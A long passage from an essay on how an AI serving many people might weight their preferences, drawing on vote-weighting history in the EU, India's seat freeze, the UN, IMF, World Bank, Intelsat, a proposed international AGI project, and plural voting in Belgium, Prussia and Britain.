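Population weights give the largest country 16 of the 30 votes, so it wins every simple-majority decision and the 14 million people elsewhere have no influence. Square-root weights give it 4 of 10 votes, so it needs at least one partner to win.

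Even then, a country's weight is only a rough guide to its chance of being decisive. If a proposal needs 6 of the 10 votes to pass, the smallest country is decisive in one of the eight ways the other three can vote, the middle two in three each, and the largest in five. Their chances are in the proportions 1, 3, 3 and 5, but the rule requires 1, 2, 3 and 4. The match improves with more countries and a suitable threshold. Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski calculated that a threshold of about 62% would make power closely match square-root weights in a union of 27.

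The coin-tossing assumption is much harder to defend. People in the same country read the same newspapers and share many interests, so they tend to lean the same way. Suppose instead that a country's support for a proposal is equally likely to be at any level from 0% to 100%. Every number of yes votes from 0 to n is then equally likely, so the chance of an exact split is 1/(n + 1). A voter among 16 million has about a sixteenth of the chance of being decisive that a voter among 1 million has, so the larger country needs 16 times the weight, in proportion to its population. In 2004, Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested the two patterns on American and European elections and found that the chance of a decisive vote was roughly proportional to 1/n. Their result undermines the main argument for the square root, at least as a description of how people vote.

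Penrose's problem arises only because delegates cast their votes as blocs. An AI that added up individual preferences could give an Estonian and a German the same weight without using square roots. If governments preferred to instruct the AI through national delegates, the choice between population and square-root weights would depend partly on how similar people's preferences are within each country. Small countries would presumably argue that their people disagree a great deal, because that would support square-root weights, which favor small countries.

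### More seats for small countries in the European Parliament

The European Parliament uses another compromise, degressive proportionality. A larger country gets at least as many seats as a smaller one, but each of its members represents more people. Germany has 96 seats, one for about every 870,000 people, and Malta has 6, one for about every 94,000, so a Maltese citizen has about nine times the weight of a German one. The treaty sets a minimum of 6 seats and a maximum of 96 for each country, but allows many different allocations within those limits.

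In 2011, a group of mathematicians suggested a formula that would give each country five seats in the European Parliament and divide the rest by population. Politicians have continued to negotiate the seats instead. When Britain left in 2020, it vacated 73 seats, and the Union gave 27 of them to countries that had too few for their population. The Union added 15 more seats before the 2024 election. No remaining country lost a seat either time, which made adjusting the shares easier, although the added seats reduced the shares of countries that gained none.

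Germany has the most people per seat in the European Parliament, and some Germans challenged the Treaty of Lisbon in their constitutional court. The court agreed in 2009 that the Parliament does not represent citizens equally, but accepted this because the Union is an association of states. It concluded that member states must keep important powers. This is close to the reasoning in *Reynolds*, where the US Supreme Court also accepted unequal votes because of the history of sovereign states. Governments bargaining over AI are sovereign too, so they could defend unequal votes in the same way.

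### India's frozen shares

India initially gave people in different states nearly equal weight. Its constitution divides seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, among the states in proportion to population, and originally required a new division after every census. The India Forum's *India’s Delimitation Dilemma* reports that after the 1971 census, the number of people per seat in the larger states ranged only from 1.03 million in Rajasthan to 1.07 million in Kerala.

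Parliament stopped redividing seats among the states in 1976, during the Emergency, when Indira Gandhi's government had suspended democracy. Birth rates were falling faster in the south than in the north, and the government did not want states to lose seats for slowing their population growth. A 2001 amendment extended the freeze until the first census after 2026, again to encourage states to stabilise their populations (Surya and Sriram 2026, *Issues for Consideration*). Like a cutoff date for digital minds, the freeze prevents a group from gaining votes by multiplying.

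The gap between states' shares of seats and their shares of the population has become large. *Delimitation After Defeat* (Tillin, Vaishnav and Robaina, 2026) reports that since 1971 the population of Bihar, in the north, has grown by about 215% and Kerala's by only 70%. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Delimitation in India and its Effect on Lok Sabha and Federalism*, an average voter in Kerala has 1.7 times as much say in choosing a member of parliament as one in Rajasthan. Tillin and colleagues add up the absolute differences between each state's share of seats and its share of the population, then halve the total. They find that about 8% of the seats, or 44 of 543, are in the wrong states.

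Southern states can appeal to their financial contribution as well as their family planning. They are richer and fund much of what the central government transfers to the north. Tillin and colleagues describe this as an informal balance, in which the south gets extra seats and the north gets extra funds. Equalising seats per person would upset the balance unless the money changed too. It would also help the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which is strongest in states with too few seats, so the south has reason to doubt that the party cares only about equality.

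In April 2026 the government tried to end the freeze. Its 131st Amendment bill would have raised the maximum size of the Lok Sabha from 550 to 850, and a companion bill would have divided the seats by the latest published census, which was from 2011. Ministers promised in debate that no state's share would fall, but neither bill said so. In the table below, the first three columns come from Surya and Sriram, and the last shows the equal increase that the government later adopted:

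| State | Seats now | 2011 census, same total | 2011 census, 50% more seats | Equal 50% increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh (north) | 80 | 89 | 133 | 120 |
| Bihar (north) | 40 | 46 | 69 | 60 |
| Tamil Nadu (south) | 39 | 32 | 48 | 59 |
| Kerala (south) | 20 | 15 | 22 | 30 |

In a house with 50% more seats, allocated by the 2011 census, Tamil Nadu would have gained nine seats, but its share would have fallen from 7.2% to 5.9%. Adding seats can keep every state from losing any, but one state's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

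The bill failed on 17 April with 298 votes in favour and 230 against, short of the 352 it needed. Seat shares were one reason, but the government had also tied the bill to a quota reserving a third of seats for women. Sen (2026), in *Women's Quota Bill Defeated in India Amid Row over Delimitation*, adds that the government had not consulted the opposition and held the vote days before an election in Tamil Nadu. In his last speech before the vote, Home Minister Amit Shah offered to write an equal 50% increase in seats for every state into the bill, but the offer came too late to win over the opposition.

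Saruparia (2026), in *Frozen by Design*, concluded from the defeat that the temporary freeze had become nearly impossible to amend in practice, although the constitution still allowed Parliament to do so. Saruparia argued that the freeze had created a group of states that benefited from it, and a two-thirds requirement let them protect it. As populations diverged, these states had more to lose, so ending the freeze became harder every year.

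The government came back in late November with the 132nd Amendment bill, which gives every state 50% more seats, according to Bar & Bench's *Constitution (132nd Amendment) Bill* (2026). IANS's *No reduction in southern states' LS seats after delimitation* (2026) reports that Shah told the upper house the 1971 census would remain the basis for dividing seats among the states until 2051. The five southern states would go from 129 of 543 seats to 195 of 816, by the law minister's figures in IANS's *Delimitation seeks to maintain the current ratio of seats among states* (2026). Their share would rise from 23.76% to 23.90% because of rounding.

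This time the bill passed. The Lok Sabha approved it on 1 December by 363 votes to 166, with ten votes more than it needed (LiveLaw, *Delimitation : Lok Sabha Passes Constitution 132nd Amendment Bill By 363-166*, 2026). The upper house followed two days later by 177 to 65 (Bakshi, *Constitution 132nd Amendment Bill On Delimitation Crosses Rajya Sabha By 177-65*, 2026). The DMK, a major party in Tamil Nadu, supported the bill (Nair, *Constitution 132nd Amendment Bill passed with 363 votes*, 2026). An opinion piece in The Avenue Mail credits the preserved shares with softening the party's resistance (*The constitutional trade-offs behind the 132nd amendment*, 2026).

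The two votes resemble an experiment, because both packages enlarged the house and brought forward the women's quota, but only the second wrote the existing shares into law. The comparison is imperfect, since the Tamil Nadu election was over by December and the opposition accused the BJP of putting pressure on members. The result is also consistent with Saruparia's argument, since Parliament was able to amend the article that contained the freeze once the amendment left the freeze itself in place.

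Multiplying every weight by 1.5 doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the options, so it gives a voter in Rajasthan no more influence relative to voters elsewhere. An equal percentage increase, which the International Monetary Fund has also used, is attractive because every party can announce a gain. Tillin and colleagues had suggested several compromises instead, including degressive allocation (larger states get more seats, but fewer per person), a fixed number of seats for each state with the rest divided by population, and an average of several censuses. Each would have reduced the south's share of seats.

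The bill is not yet law. At least 14 of the 28 state legislatures must ratify it before the president can sign it, according to IANS's *Rajya Sabha asks states to ratify constitution 132nd Amendment Bill 2026* (2026). Five ratified it on 7 December. Ratification should meet little difficulty because the BJP and its allies govern 20 states, according to The Hitavada's *5 States ratify 132nd Constitutional Amendment* (2026).

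Indian courts seem unlikely to give northern voters equal weight, as the US Supreme Court did for voters in Atlanta. India's Supreme Court can strike down even a constitutional amendment that damages what the Court calls the basic structure of the constitution. But *Supreme Court Refuses To Entertain Plea Challenging Freeze* (Jain, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Court refused to hear a challenge to the 1971 freeze and suggested that the petitioner take the matter to the authorities. The constitution also generally shields the orders of the commission that draws the new districts from judicial review, according to LiveLaw's *Can Delimitation Commission's Decisions Be Challenged In Courts?* (2026).

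The dispute may now move inside the states, where the commission will redraw the districts. During Assam's ratification debate, its chief minister argued against giving an area more seats only because more people live there, as he wanted to protect indigenous people and small tribal groups. He warned of "a huge conflict" if population alone determined the seats (The Sentinel, *Assam Assembly Ratifies 132nd Constitutional Amendment Bill*, 2026).

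### Who had to agree

In all three unions, the outcome depended heavily on whose consent the change required. The delegates in Philadelphia voted by state, and the result favoured states. India's bill had to pass a house elected under the frozen shares and then go to the state legislatures, which each have an equal say in ratification. The 14 least populous Indian states, with about 12% of the country's people, could ratify it on their own. Anyone negotiating weights for an AI would therefore do well to look first at how the negotiators vote.

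The most complete moves towards weighting persons equally were made by people who did not need the consent of those who lost voting weight. The US Supreme Court imposed districts of equal population in 1964, and the Fourteenth Amendment had the backing of a victorious army. India's constitution weighted states by population from the start, but many of those states had been provinces of a single colony and could not easily have refused to join. The US Constitution of 1787 and the Lisbon Treaty, which were both negotiated, moved only part of the way towards weighting by population, and the smaller states kept an equal vote that could block the larger ones.

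The US House of Representatives is the best evidence that population weights can survive large shifts in numbers. New York had 45 seats in the 1930s and has 26 now, while California has gone from 20 to 52. Congress had earlier prevented most seat losses by enlarging the House as the country grew. When it stopped, members from states that stood to lose seats blocked any new division for the whole of the 1920s. A 1929 law made the division automatic after each census unless Congress decided otherwise, so members no longer had to vote for their own state's loss. India's constitution also called for regular divisions, but its Parliament suspended them once the losses looked serious. Automatic rules therefore help as long as the likely losers cannot gather enough votes to suspend them. An AI that updated people's weights from a headcount might be better protected than either legislature.

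Governments would still have to accept such a formula before launch, and those with leading AI projects could refuse. No court could compel them, and forcing them by conquest would bring about what equal weighting is supposed to prevent. If they bargained as the American and European states did, they would probably give some weight to population and keep some for each government. A union can do this with two chambers or a double majority, because if a proposal fails either test, the existing law stays in place. An AI that has to choose between a forest and a reservoir may have no such default. The governments would then have to combine both principles in a single set of weights, as the European Parliament does with its seats, and there would be no obvious point to settle on between equal weight for persons and equal weight for states.

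## International bodies: one vote per state, votes by money, and vetoes

Governments have also set up institutions meant to serve the whole world, which are closer in scale to a bargain over a superintelligence than any federation is. None of them weights people equally. The United Nations (UN) General Assembly gives each state one vote, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank allocate votes mostly by money, and the satellite organisation Intelsat allocated them by how much each member used its system.

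### Equal votes and five vetoes

In 1907, delegates from 44 states met at The Hague and tried to create a permanent world court. The great powers wanted permanent seats for themselves, with the other states taking turns according to rank. Ruy Barbosa of Brazil objected that sovereignty has no degrees, so every state should have the same right to appoint a judge. Small states also had a practical reason to accept this legal argument. Rules are a weak state's main protection against strong ones, and it loses that protection if the strong states choose who interprets them. The conference approved a plan for the court that left out how to choose the judges, and the court never opened. The League of Nations resolved the problem in 1920 by requiring judges to win a majority both in its Assembly, where all members had equal votes, and in its Council, where the great powers had permanent seats.

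The founders of the UN struck a similar compromise in 1945. Every member has one vote in the General Assembly. In the Security Council, which can order sanctions and authorise military action, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each got a veto. Many smaller states disliked this, but an Australian proposal to narrow the veto failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Tom Connally, a US senator, told the delegates that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his copy. The small states' disagreement point, the outcome if they reached no deal, was a world without the UN, and most of them preferred a UN with vetoes.

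India has about 1.46 billion people and Tuvalu has about 10,000, so equal votes in the UN General Assembly give a Tuvaluan roughly 146,000 times the weight of an Indian. Equal votes for states also reward anyone who can increase the number of states, much as equal votes for digital minds would reward copying. The Soviet government first requested seats for all 16 of its republics, then settled for three votes, one each for the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia. The same territory has had 15 votes since the Soviet Union broke up.

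Two-thirds of the members, including all five with vetoes, must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter. In 1963, newly independent African and Asian states pushed through an amendment that gave the Security Council four more temporary seats. Only one of the five had voted for it in the Assembly, but all of them ratified it by 1965. The amendment did not change their vetoes. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan campaigned for permanent seats in 2005 and failed.

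### Paying a quarter of the budget

The United States, the UN's largest contributor, attacked the Assembly's equal votes in the 1980s. It paid 25% of the UN budget but had only one of 159 votes on how to spend it. In 1985, Congress passed the Kassebaum-Solomon Amendment. The Heritage Foundation's *The Legal Case for Cutting U.S. Funding for the United Nations* quotes its text, which limited the US payment to 20% of the budget until members had budget votes "proportionate to the contribution" each made.

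The amendment cost the UN about $42 million, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *UN reform vote improves prospect of restored US funding*. That was a fifth of the $210 million the United States owed for the year. With other cuts, it brought the amount withheld to $110 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials Cheer Adoption of Fiscal Reform by United Nations*.

Weighted votes would have required a Charter amendment, which small states had no reason to support. In December 1986 the Assembly instead let a 21-member committee set a ceiling on the budget by consensus, which gave every member, including the United States, a way to block spending. Kassebaum had already indicated that she would accept something like this. The Soviet Union, another large contributor, cooperated with the Americans. The US ambassador, Vernon Walters, called the arrangement "a two-way veto"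 and said that if the members could not agree, they would be back where they started.

The practice of consensus depended on a political understanding, and the Assembly kept its power to vote. In 2007 it approved a budget by 142 votes to 1, with the United States against. In 2000, after years of unpaid American dues, it had also agreed to lower the US share of the budget from 25% to 22%, so the largest contributor paid a smaller share for the same one vote. Equal votes survived because the states that would lose from a change had to consent to it, and because the United States had less need for extra voting weight when it could get much of what it wanted by withholding money.

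Others have proposed weighted votes without threatening anyone. The geographer Joseph Schwartzberg suggested in 2013 that each country's weight in the Assembly should be the average of three numbers:

weight = (share of population + share of UN budget + 1/193) / 3

Schwartzberg's formula gives a third of the weight each to a country's share of world population, its share of the budget, and its share of membership, which is the same for each of the 193 members. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people and pays 22% of the budget, so it would get 8.9% of the votes. India has 17.8% of the people and pays about 1%, so it would get about 6.5%, and Tuvalu would get 0.17%. Equal thirds are simple, but a country that would do better with a half and two quarters could propose those just as easily. Most states have few people and pay little, so they would have a smaller share of the votes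 than under one vote per state. The members have never adopted his formula or the square-root votes that Penrose proposed for an assembly of nations.

### How money becomes votes at the IMF

The IMF lends to countries that are running short of foreign currency. Each member pays in a quota, which roughly reflects the size of its economy and influences how much it can borrow. The case for weighting votes by quota is that rich countries would be unlikely to contribute if the borrowers could outvote them on how to lend the money.

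Each member of the International Monetary Fund gets the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDR) of its quota. The SDR is the Fund's unit of account and was worth $1.38 in January 2026. Basic votes make up 5.502% of all votes, under an amendment whose text the Parliament of Australia has published.

The quotas that the IMF (2026) listed for the end of January add up to SDR 476,372 million, or 4,763,720 votes. Since these are 94.498% of all votes, the total is 4,763,720 / 0.94498, or about 5.04 million. The basic votes are the remaining 277,360, and dividing them among 191 members gives 1,452 each. This matches the 4,459 votes that Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, reports for Ethiopia, whose quota accounts for 3,007 of them. The same calculation for five members gives:

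| Member | Votes from quota | Basic votes | Share of all votes | Votes per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 829,942 | 1,452 | 16.49% | about 2,400 |
| China | 304,829 | 1,452 | 6.08% | about 220 |
| India | 131,144 | 1,452 | 2.63% | about 90 |
| Ethiopia | 3,007 | 1,452 | 0.09% | about 33 |
| Tuvalu | 25 | 1,452 | 0.03% | about 150,000 |

An American has about 27 times the voting weight of an Indian, and a Tuvaluan has about 60 times that of an American. Tuvalu is an exception because basic votes greatly increase the weight per person in a country with so few people. Tricontinental, a left-wing research institute, calculates that on average a person in the rich countries of the Global North counts as much as nine people in the Global South.

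Each member of the Fund used to have a fixed 250 basic votes. These made up about 11% of all votes when the Fund began. Over the following decades, the Fund raised quotas but left the 250 unchanged, so basic votes had shrunk to about 2% of the total by the early 2000s, and small countries lost voting share without anyone having to propose it.

The amendment, agreed in 2008 and in effect from 2011, roughly tripled the basic votes and fixed their share of the total instead of their number. According to the IMF, Tuvalu went from 268 votes, or 0.01% of the total, to 755 votes, or 0.03%. The American share barely changed, from 16.74% to 16.75%, because some quotas, including the American one, rose at the same time. The amendment restored the basic votes to only about half of their original share, but growth in quotas can no longer erode it. In an AI system that weights votes, a group that accepts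 a fixed number of votes would likewise have to check that growth in the total doesn't shrink its share.

### Keeping a veto with fewer votes

The IMF's original rules, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, required four-fifths of the votes to change quotas. The United States had about a third of the votes then, so no change could pass without it. The current *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* require 85%. The United States now has 16.49% of the votes, which is enough to block a change under this threshold but would not be enough under the old one.

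The World Bank has a similar system. Its *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* lists the United States with 466,319 of the 2,918,202 votes in the Bank's main lending arm in April 2026, or 15.98%, and Tuvalu with 1,359. These figures are consistent with each member having 857 basic votes plus one vote for each $100,000 of capital. In 1989 the Bank's members raised the majority needed to amend its rules from 80% to 85%, so the United States could keep its veto while letting its share fall below 20%.

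A declining power may therefore accept less weight if the others also raise the threshold for change. Without such protection, it will probably resist even small losses of weight. But a higher threshold also makes later corrections harder. In 2010, IMF members agreed to double quotas and shift shares towards emerging economies, but the US Congress took five years to approve the change. In the meantime, China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has more than a quarter of the votes and a veto of its own. Slow reform at the older institutions was probably one of China's several motives.

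### The same increase for everyone

Shares have hardly moved since. In December 2023, members approved the Sixteenth General Review of Quotas, which would raise every quota by 50%, an "equiproportional increase" (IMF 2023). Because basic votes are now a fixed share of the total, they would also rise by half, and every member's share would stay the same. Under the old rule, which gave each member a fixed 250 basic votes, Tuvalu's share would have fallen by about 30%. India's uniform increase in parliamentary seats works the same way.

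Many countries had demanded a reallocation of votes, and the decision to raise IMF quotas by 50% was not unanimous, according to Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas*. The increase left each country's share unchanged, which was a selling point in Washington. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* explains that the United States would keep its veto and no country would gain power relative to others.

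Even so, the increase had not taken effect by the autumn of 2026. It needs the written consent of members with 85% of the quotas, as the IMF (2025) explains, and the United States has 17.4%, enough to block the increase. If it consented, the United States would pay in about $57 billion more, offset by a smaller commitment to lend to the Fund. In April 2026 the Fund's head, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would approve this within the year, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026). In May the board extended the deadline for consent by another six months, to 15 November (IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026)). In mid-October the US Treasury was still trying to persuade Congress, as *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports.

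The dispute over shares has moved to the next review. Nordquist and Christoph (2024) expect that review to conclude in 2028 and think members will see the result as illegitimate unless large economies such as China and India gain votes. They note that the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China a much larger role. In April 2026 the Fund's ministerial committee endorsed principles to guide the talks, and the G24 (2026), a group of developing countries, called for "timely and meaningful progress". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants any realignment to follow a new quota formula and countries' positions in the world economy.

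None of these parties is asking for votes to be allocated by population. The Fund's present quota formula depends on national income, openness to trade, the variability of trade and capital flows, and currency reserves. China has about 6% of the total quota but about a sixth of the world's economy, so it can argue for more weight using the Fund's existing criteria. Even the two most populous countries have had an easier argument to make than that each person should count equally.

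### Intelsat's votes by use

The most direct attempt to apply this history to AI is Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which describes how Intelsat worked. Eleven countries founded the organisation in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites, and its membership grew quickly.

Each member's votes depended on its use of the system, which did not exist yet, so the founders estimated use from international telephone traffic. The US estimate also included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as calls to Hawaii, and the United States started with 60.1% of the votes. A cap on new members' votes kept it above 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed American support plus another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States had to persuade at least some Europeans. If the members could not agree within 60 days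 on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The United States kept the first negotiations away from the UN, partly because it expected developing countries to want one vote per nation. Its European partners considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised they lacked the technology. They accepted American dominance in return for a promise to negotiate permanent terms later, by which time everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk.

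The United States kept that promise. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its share at 40% however much it used the system, and took management away from the American company that ran it. They also added an assembly in which every country had one vote. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, after competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables weakened their reasons for keeping it.

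Stake weighting adjusted to a shift in power more smoothly here than it has at the IMF. Stakes were measured by use of the system, so they could change without a new bargain, and the founders had agreed in advance to renegotiate. The majority that the United States gave up was also only over telephone links, which mattered less than control of a superintelligence would.

### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the model into a draft treaty. Forethought presents it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that are essential for making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invest in a single project to build AGI and ban the largest training runs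 outside it. Votes would follow equity, divided as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, divided equally | 5% |
| All countries in good standing, divided by population | 5% |
| For sale to other members, companies and individuals | 23% |

Countries would be in good standing if they had neither trained frontier models without permission nor attacked members. Companies could buy equity but would not get votes.

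The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, including what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The founders have 67% of the equity, so together they could narrowly meet the first test without anyone else. If companies bought the whole 23% and its votes disappeared, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and would meet the first test alone. To meet the second, it would still need six of the nine founders to agree.

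Forethought admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people. It defends the plan as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control, since the likely alternative is an AI under American control. The eight other founders have more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964, because they could offer talent, money and chip-making equipment, and threaten to withhold them. The draft also adds physical safeguards against the United States taking over. Half of the data centres would be outside the country, all founders would have access to kill switches, and each would hold part of the encrypted model.

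Like Intelsat, the project would begin under temporary terms, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In 1964 both sides expected the American lead to shrink. AGI could increase that lead instead, and Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to give up influence. The other founders would rely more on the kill switches than on the promise of permanent terms.

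### Untried, but also unwanted by governments

Population would determine only 5% of the equity in this project. The next table compares the weight of one citizen in each body, with an Indian citizen's weight set to 1. The last row assumes that nearly all countries are in good standing and that India and Tuvalu buy no extra equity.

| Body | Indian | American | Tuvaluan |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 1 | 4 | 146,000 |
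| World Bank | 1 | 23 | 2,300 |
| IMF | 1 | 27 | 1,600 |
| Forethought's proposed project | 1 | 240 | 4,100 |

No world body has ever given persons equal weight, so there is no evidence at the international level on whether such a rule would resist amendment or survive a shift in power. The closest evidence is that equal votes for states in the UN General Assembly, like those in the US Senate, have survived large shifts in numbers and power.

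There is more evidence about whether governments would accept equal weighting at all, and it is discouraging. When governments have designed world bodies, they have repeatedly settled on equal votes for states, votes by money, or vetoes. If equal weight for persons were as obvious to them as Yudkowsky hopes, they would presumably have come closer to it at least once. One reason they haven't is that they were choosing for themselves, and a government naturally thinks of governments as the parties, just as players in bargaining experiments thought of themselves as the parties. The people who would have gained most were also missing from the negotiations. In 1945 almost a third of humanity lived in colonies or other dependent territories, and India, which sent a delegation to the founding conference, was still under British rule.

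Equal voting has also lasted mainly in bodies that can compel states to do little. Most General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. The budget is one of the few matters on which the Assembly can bind its members, and the United States attacked equal voting on it. Powerful states have insisted on more voting weight or a veto in institutions that can lend large sums or authorise war. A superintelligence would have far more power than any of these institutions, so powerful states would probably insist even harder on unequal votes.

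However, an organisation's voting weights need not carry over to the AI it builds. The founders in Forethought's proposal could use their unequal votes to choose a system that counts every person equally. The draft treaty suggests forbidding an AI that is loyal to one country or one person. Founders who distrusted one another might find equal weighting of persons a convenient neutral choice. But they would give up a lot of influence, because their countries would hold 67% of the equity and have only about 9% of the world's people. The American government would have to vote for a system in which Americans had about 4% of the weight.

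## Extra votes for property, education and shares

Governments can defend unequal votes between states by appealing to state sovereignty. Citizens of a single country have no such sovereignty, so anyone who wants unequal votes among them has to argue that some people should count for more than others. Prussia, Belgium and Britain all gave some voters extra weight in parliamentary elections but eventually stopped. Companies mostly moved in the opposite direction, from limiting large shareholders' votes to giving one vote per share.

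### Mill's extra votes for the educated

John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that nearly everyone should have a vote, but that some people should have more than one. He expected manual labourers to outnumber all other voters and feared that they would pass laws in their own interest. He argued that when two people disagree about a shared concern, one has to give way, and it is worse if the wiser one does. He proposed giving two or more votes to graduates and to people in demanding occupations, such as foremen, merchants and lawyers. Anyone else, however poor, could earn extra votes by passing an open examination.

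Mill insisted that the people with extra votes must never outweigh everyone else, because they too could then pass laws in their own interest. He also opposed extra votes for property, which he called "supremely odious" and expected to discredit the whole idea of extra votes. He would still have kept Britain's existing extra votes for property until a better test of education was available.

Miller (2015), in *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government*, argues that Mill meant extra votes to be permanent, though many interpreters have thought he wanted them only during a transition to equal votes. Mill predicted that only a fool would take offence at extra votes if people could understand the reasons for them. He later admitted in his *Autobiography* that nobody had favoured the plan, because those who wanted unequal votes wanted them based on property.

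### Up to three votes in Belgium

Belgium came closest to trying Mill's plan. Until 1893, only men who paid enough tax could vote, about 2% of the population. That April, the Labour Party called a general strike for equal male suffrage, and parliament offered a compromise, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Why did Belgium adopt proportional representation?* The Belgian Senate's *Suffrage universel pur et simple* (2019) lists the rules for the lower house:

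- Every man aged 25 or over had one vote.
- A father aged 35 or over had an extra vote if he paid at least 5 francs in tax on his home.
- A man had an extra vote if he owned property worth 2,000 francs or received 100 francs a year in interest.
- A man with higher education had up to two extra votes.

Nobody could have more than three votes in total. The electorate grew to 21% of the population, and in 1894 the votes were distributed as follows:

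| Votes per man | Men | Share of men | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 854,000 | 62% | 40% |
| 2 | 294,000 | 21% | 28% |
| 3 | 223,000 | 16% | 32% |

The 38% of men with extra votes had 60% of all votes, so the system broke Mill's limit from the start. Liberal and Catholic politicians had accepted it as a way to dilute the workers' votes. According to a paper printed by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives after the 1898 election, the governing Catholics led by only a few thousand votes out of more than two million and would have lost that lead without their larger share of the extra votes, so a minority was governing the country.

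Workers again held general strikes for equal votes in 1902 and 1913, but neither strike won them. After the First World War the Catholics dropped their opposition, and in November 1919 Belgium held an election in which every man aged 21 or over had one vote. The election law also gave a vote to some widows and mothers of soldiers killed in the war. Parliament passed this law before amending the constitution, which still prescribed the extra votes and required a two-thirds majority for any change. The amendment rule therefore gave the extra votes little protection once their main defenders had given up.

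### Prussia's three classes of taxpayer

The Prussian king imposed a harsher system in 1849, after dissolving a lower house that men had elected with equal votes. Each municipality ranked its voters by the direct taxes they paid and divided them into three classes, each paying a third of the total. Each class chose the same number of electors, who chose the members of parliament. If one man paid 1,000 marks, nine others paid 1,000 between them, and 90 more paid the remaining 1,000, the first man had as much weight as the 90 combined.

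Becker and Hornung (2020), in *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-Class Franchise*, report that the first class contained less than 5% of voters on average, and that a first-class vote had about 17.5 times the weight of a third-class one. People voted by a show of hands, so landlords and employers could see how their tenants and workers voted. The Social Democrats won no seats until 1908. In 1913 they received about 28% of the vote and 10 of the 443 seats.

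Under this rule, voting weights changed as wealth shifted, without anyone amending them. As industry grew, factory owners paid more tax and pushed some landowners out of the upper classes. Becker and Hornung analysed 329 recorded votes in parliament from 1867 to 1903 and found that members from places with more unequal voting weights supported more liberal policies, which suited industrialists. However, the system had no way to accommodate the growing power of organised workers.

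Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian prime minister, said in 1867 that no state had devised a more absurd or wretched electoral law than Prussia's. VoxEU notes that parliament nonetheless repeatedly rejected reform until 1918, with members from areas dominated by large landowners leading the resistance. The Kaiser promised equal votes in 1917, when he needed support for the war, but the lower house voted them down. Revolution ended the system in November 1918.

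Officials in Saxony tried to calculate how many extra votes would keep the Social Democrats weak. Red Saxony's *Expected Support for Social Democracy, by Number of Ballots Awarded, 1909* describes how a government statistician estimated each group's support for the party. Officials concluded that giving some voters extra ballots could hold the party to about 15 of 91 seats, but it won 25.

### Britain's second votes

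British voters could vote where they lived and again where they had property or business premises, and graduates of some universities elected their own members of parliament. About half a million people had more than one vote before the First World War. The House of Lords blocked a Liberal attempt to end plural voting in 1906. A 1918 law let nearly all men and many women vote, but still allowed a second vote for graduates or people with business premises.

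By 1945 the second votes had little effect on national results. Graduates elected 12 of the 640 members, and there were about 50,000 business votes in an electorate of 33 million. A Labour government abolished both kinds in 1948. Winston Churchill, then leading the opposition, promised to restore the university seats, but did not do so after returning to power in 1951. Restoring them would have required a parliament elected by equal votes to reduce the relative weight of most of the people who had elected it.

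### The best weight on a question of fact

The best argument for merit weighting applies to questions that have a right answer. Suppose an AI wants to know whether a proposed dam will hold and starts at even odds. An engineer who is right 90% of the time says it will. She is nine times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false, so the odds become 9 to 1 in favour. Someone who is right 60% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

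If people make their mistakes independently, these factors multiply. Five people at 60% who disagree with the engineer shift the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the AI should still believe her. Six shift them by about 11.4, so the AI should believe them. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives each person's best weight in a vote:

w = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the person's chance of being right. The engineer has a weight of about 2.20, and the others have 0.41 each. Someone no better than a coin toss gets zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their answer is evidence for the opposite.

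The formula can help a small group considerably. If the engineer votes with four people who are each right 60% of the time, an equal vote gives the right answer 79% of the time, while under the best weights she decides alone and is right 90% of the time. Large groups gain less, since a majority of 1,001 independent people who are each right 60% of the time would almost never be wrong. But people who get their views from the same newspaper tend to make the same mistakes, which makes both the formula and the majority less reliable.

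The formula doesn't carry over easily to values. Even if Ann and Ben both knew everything about the valley, she might still want a forest while he wanted a reservoir. Neither would have made a mistake that a better-informed voter could correct. Even if moral questions have right answers, as some philosophers think, estimating someone's p requires questions whose answers are already known, and people with different values would not agree on them.

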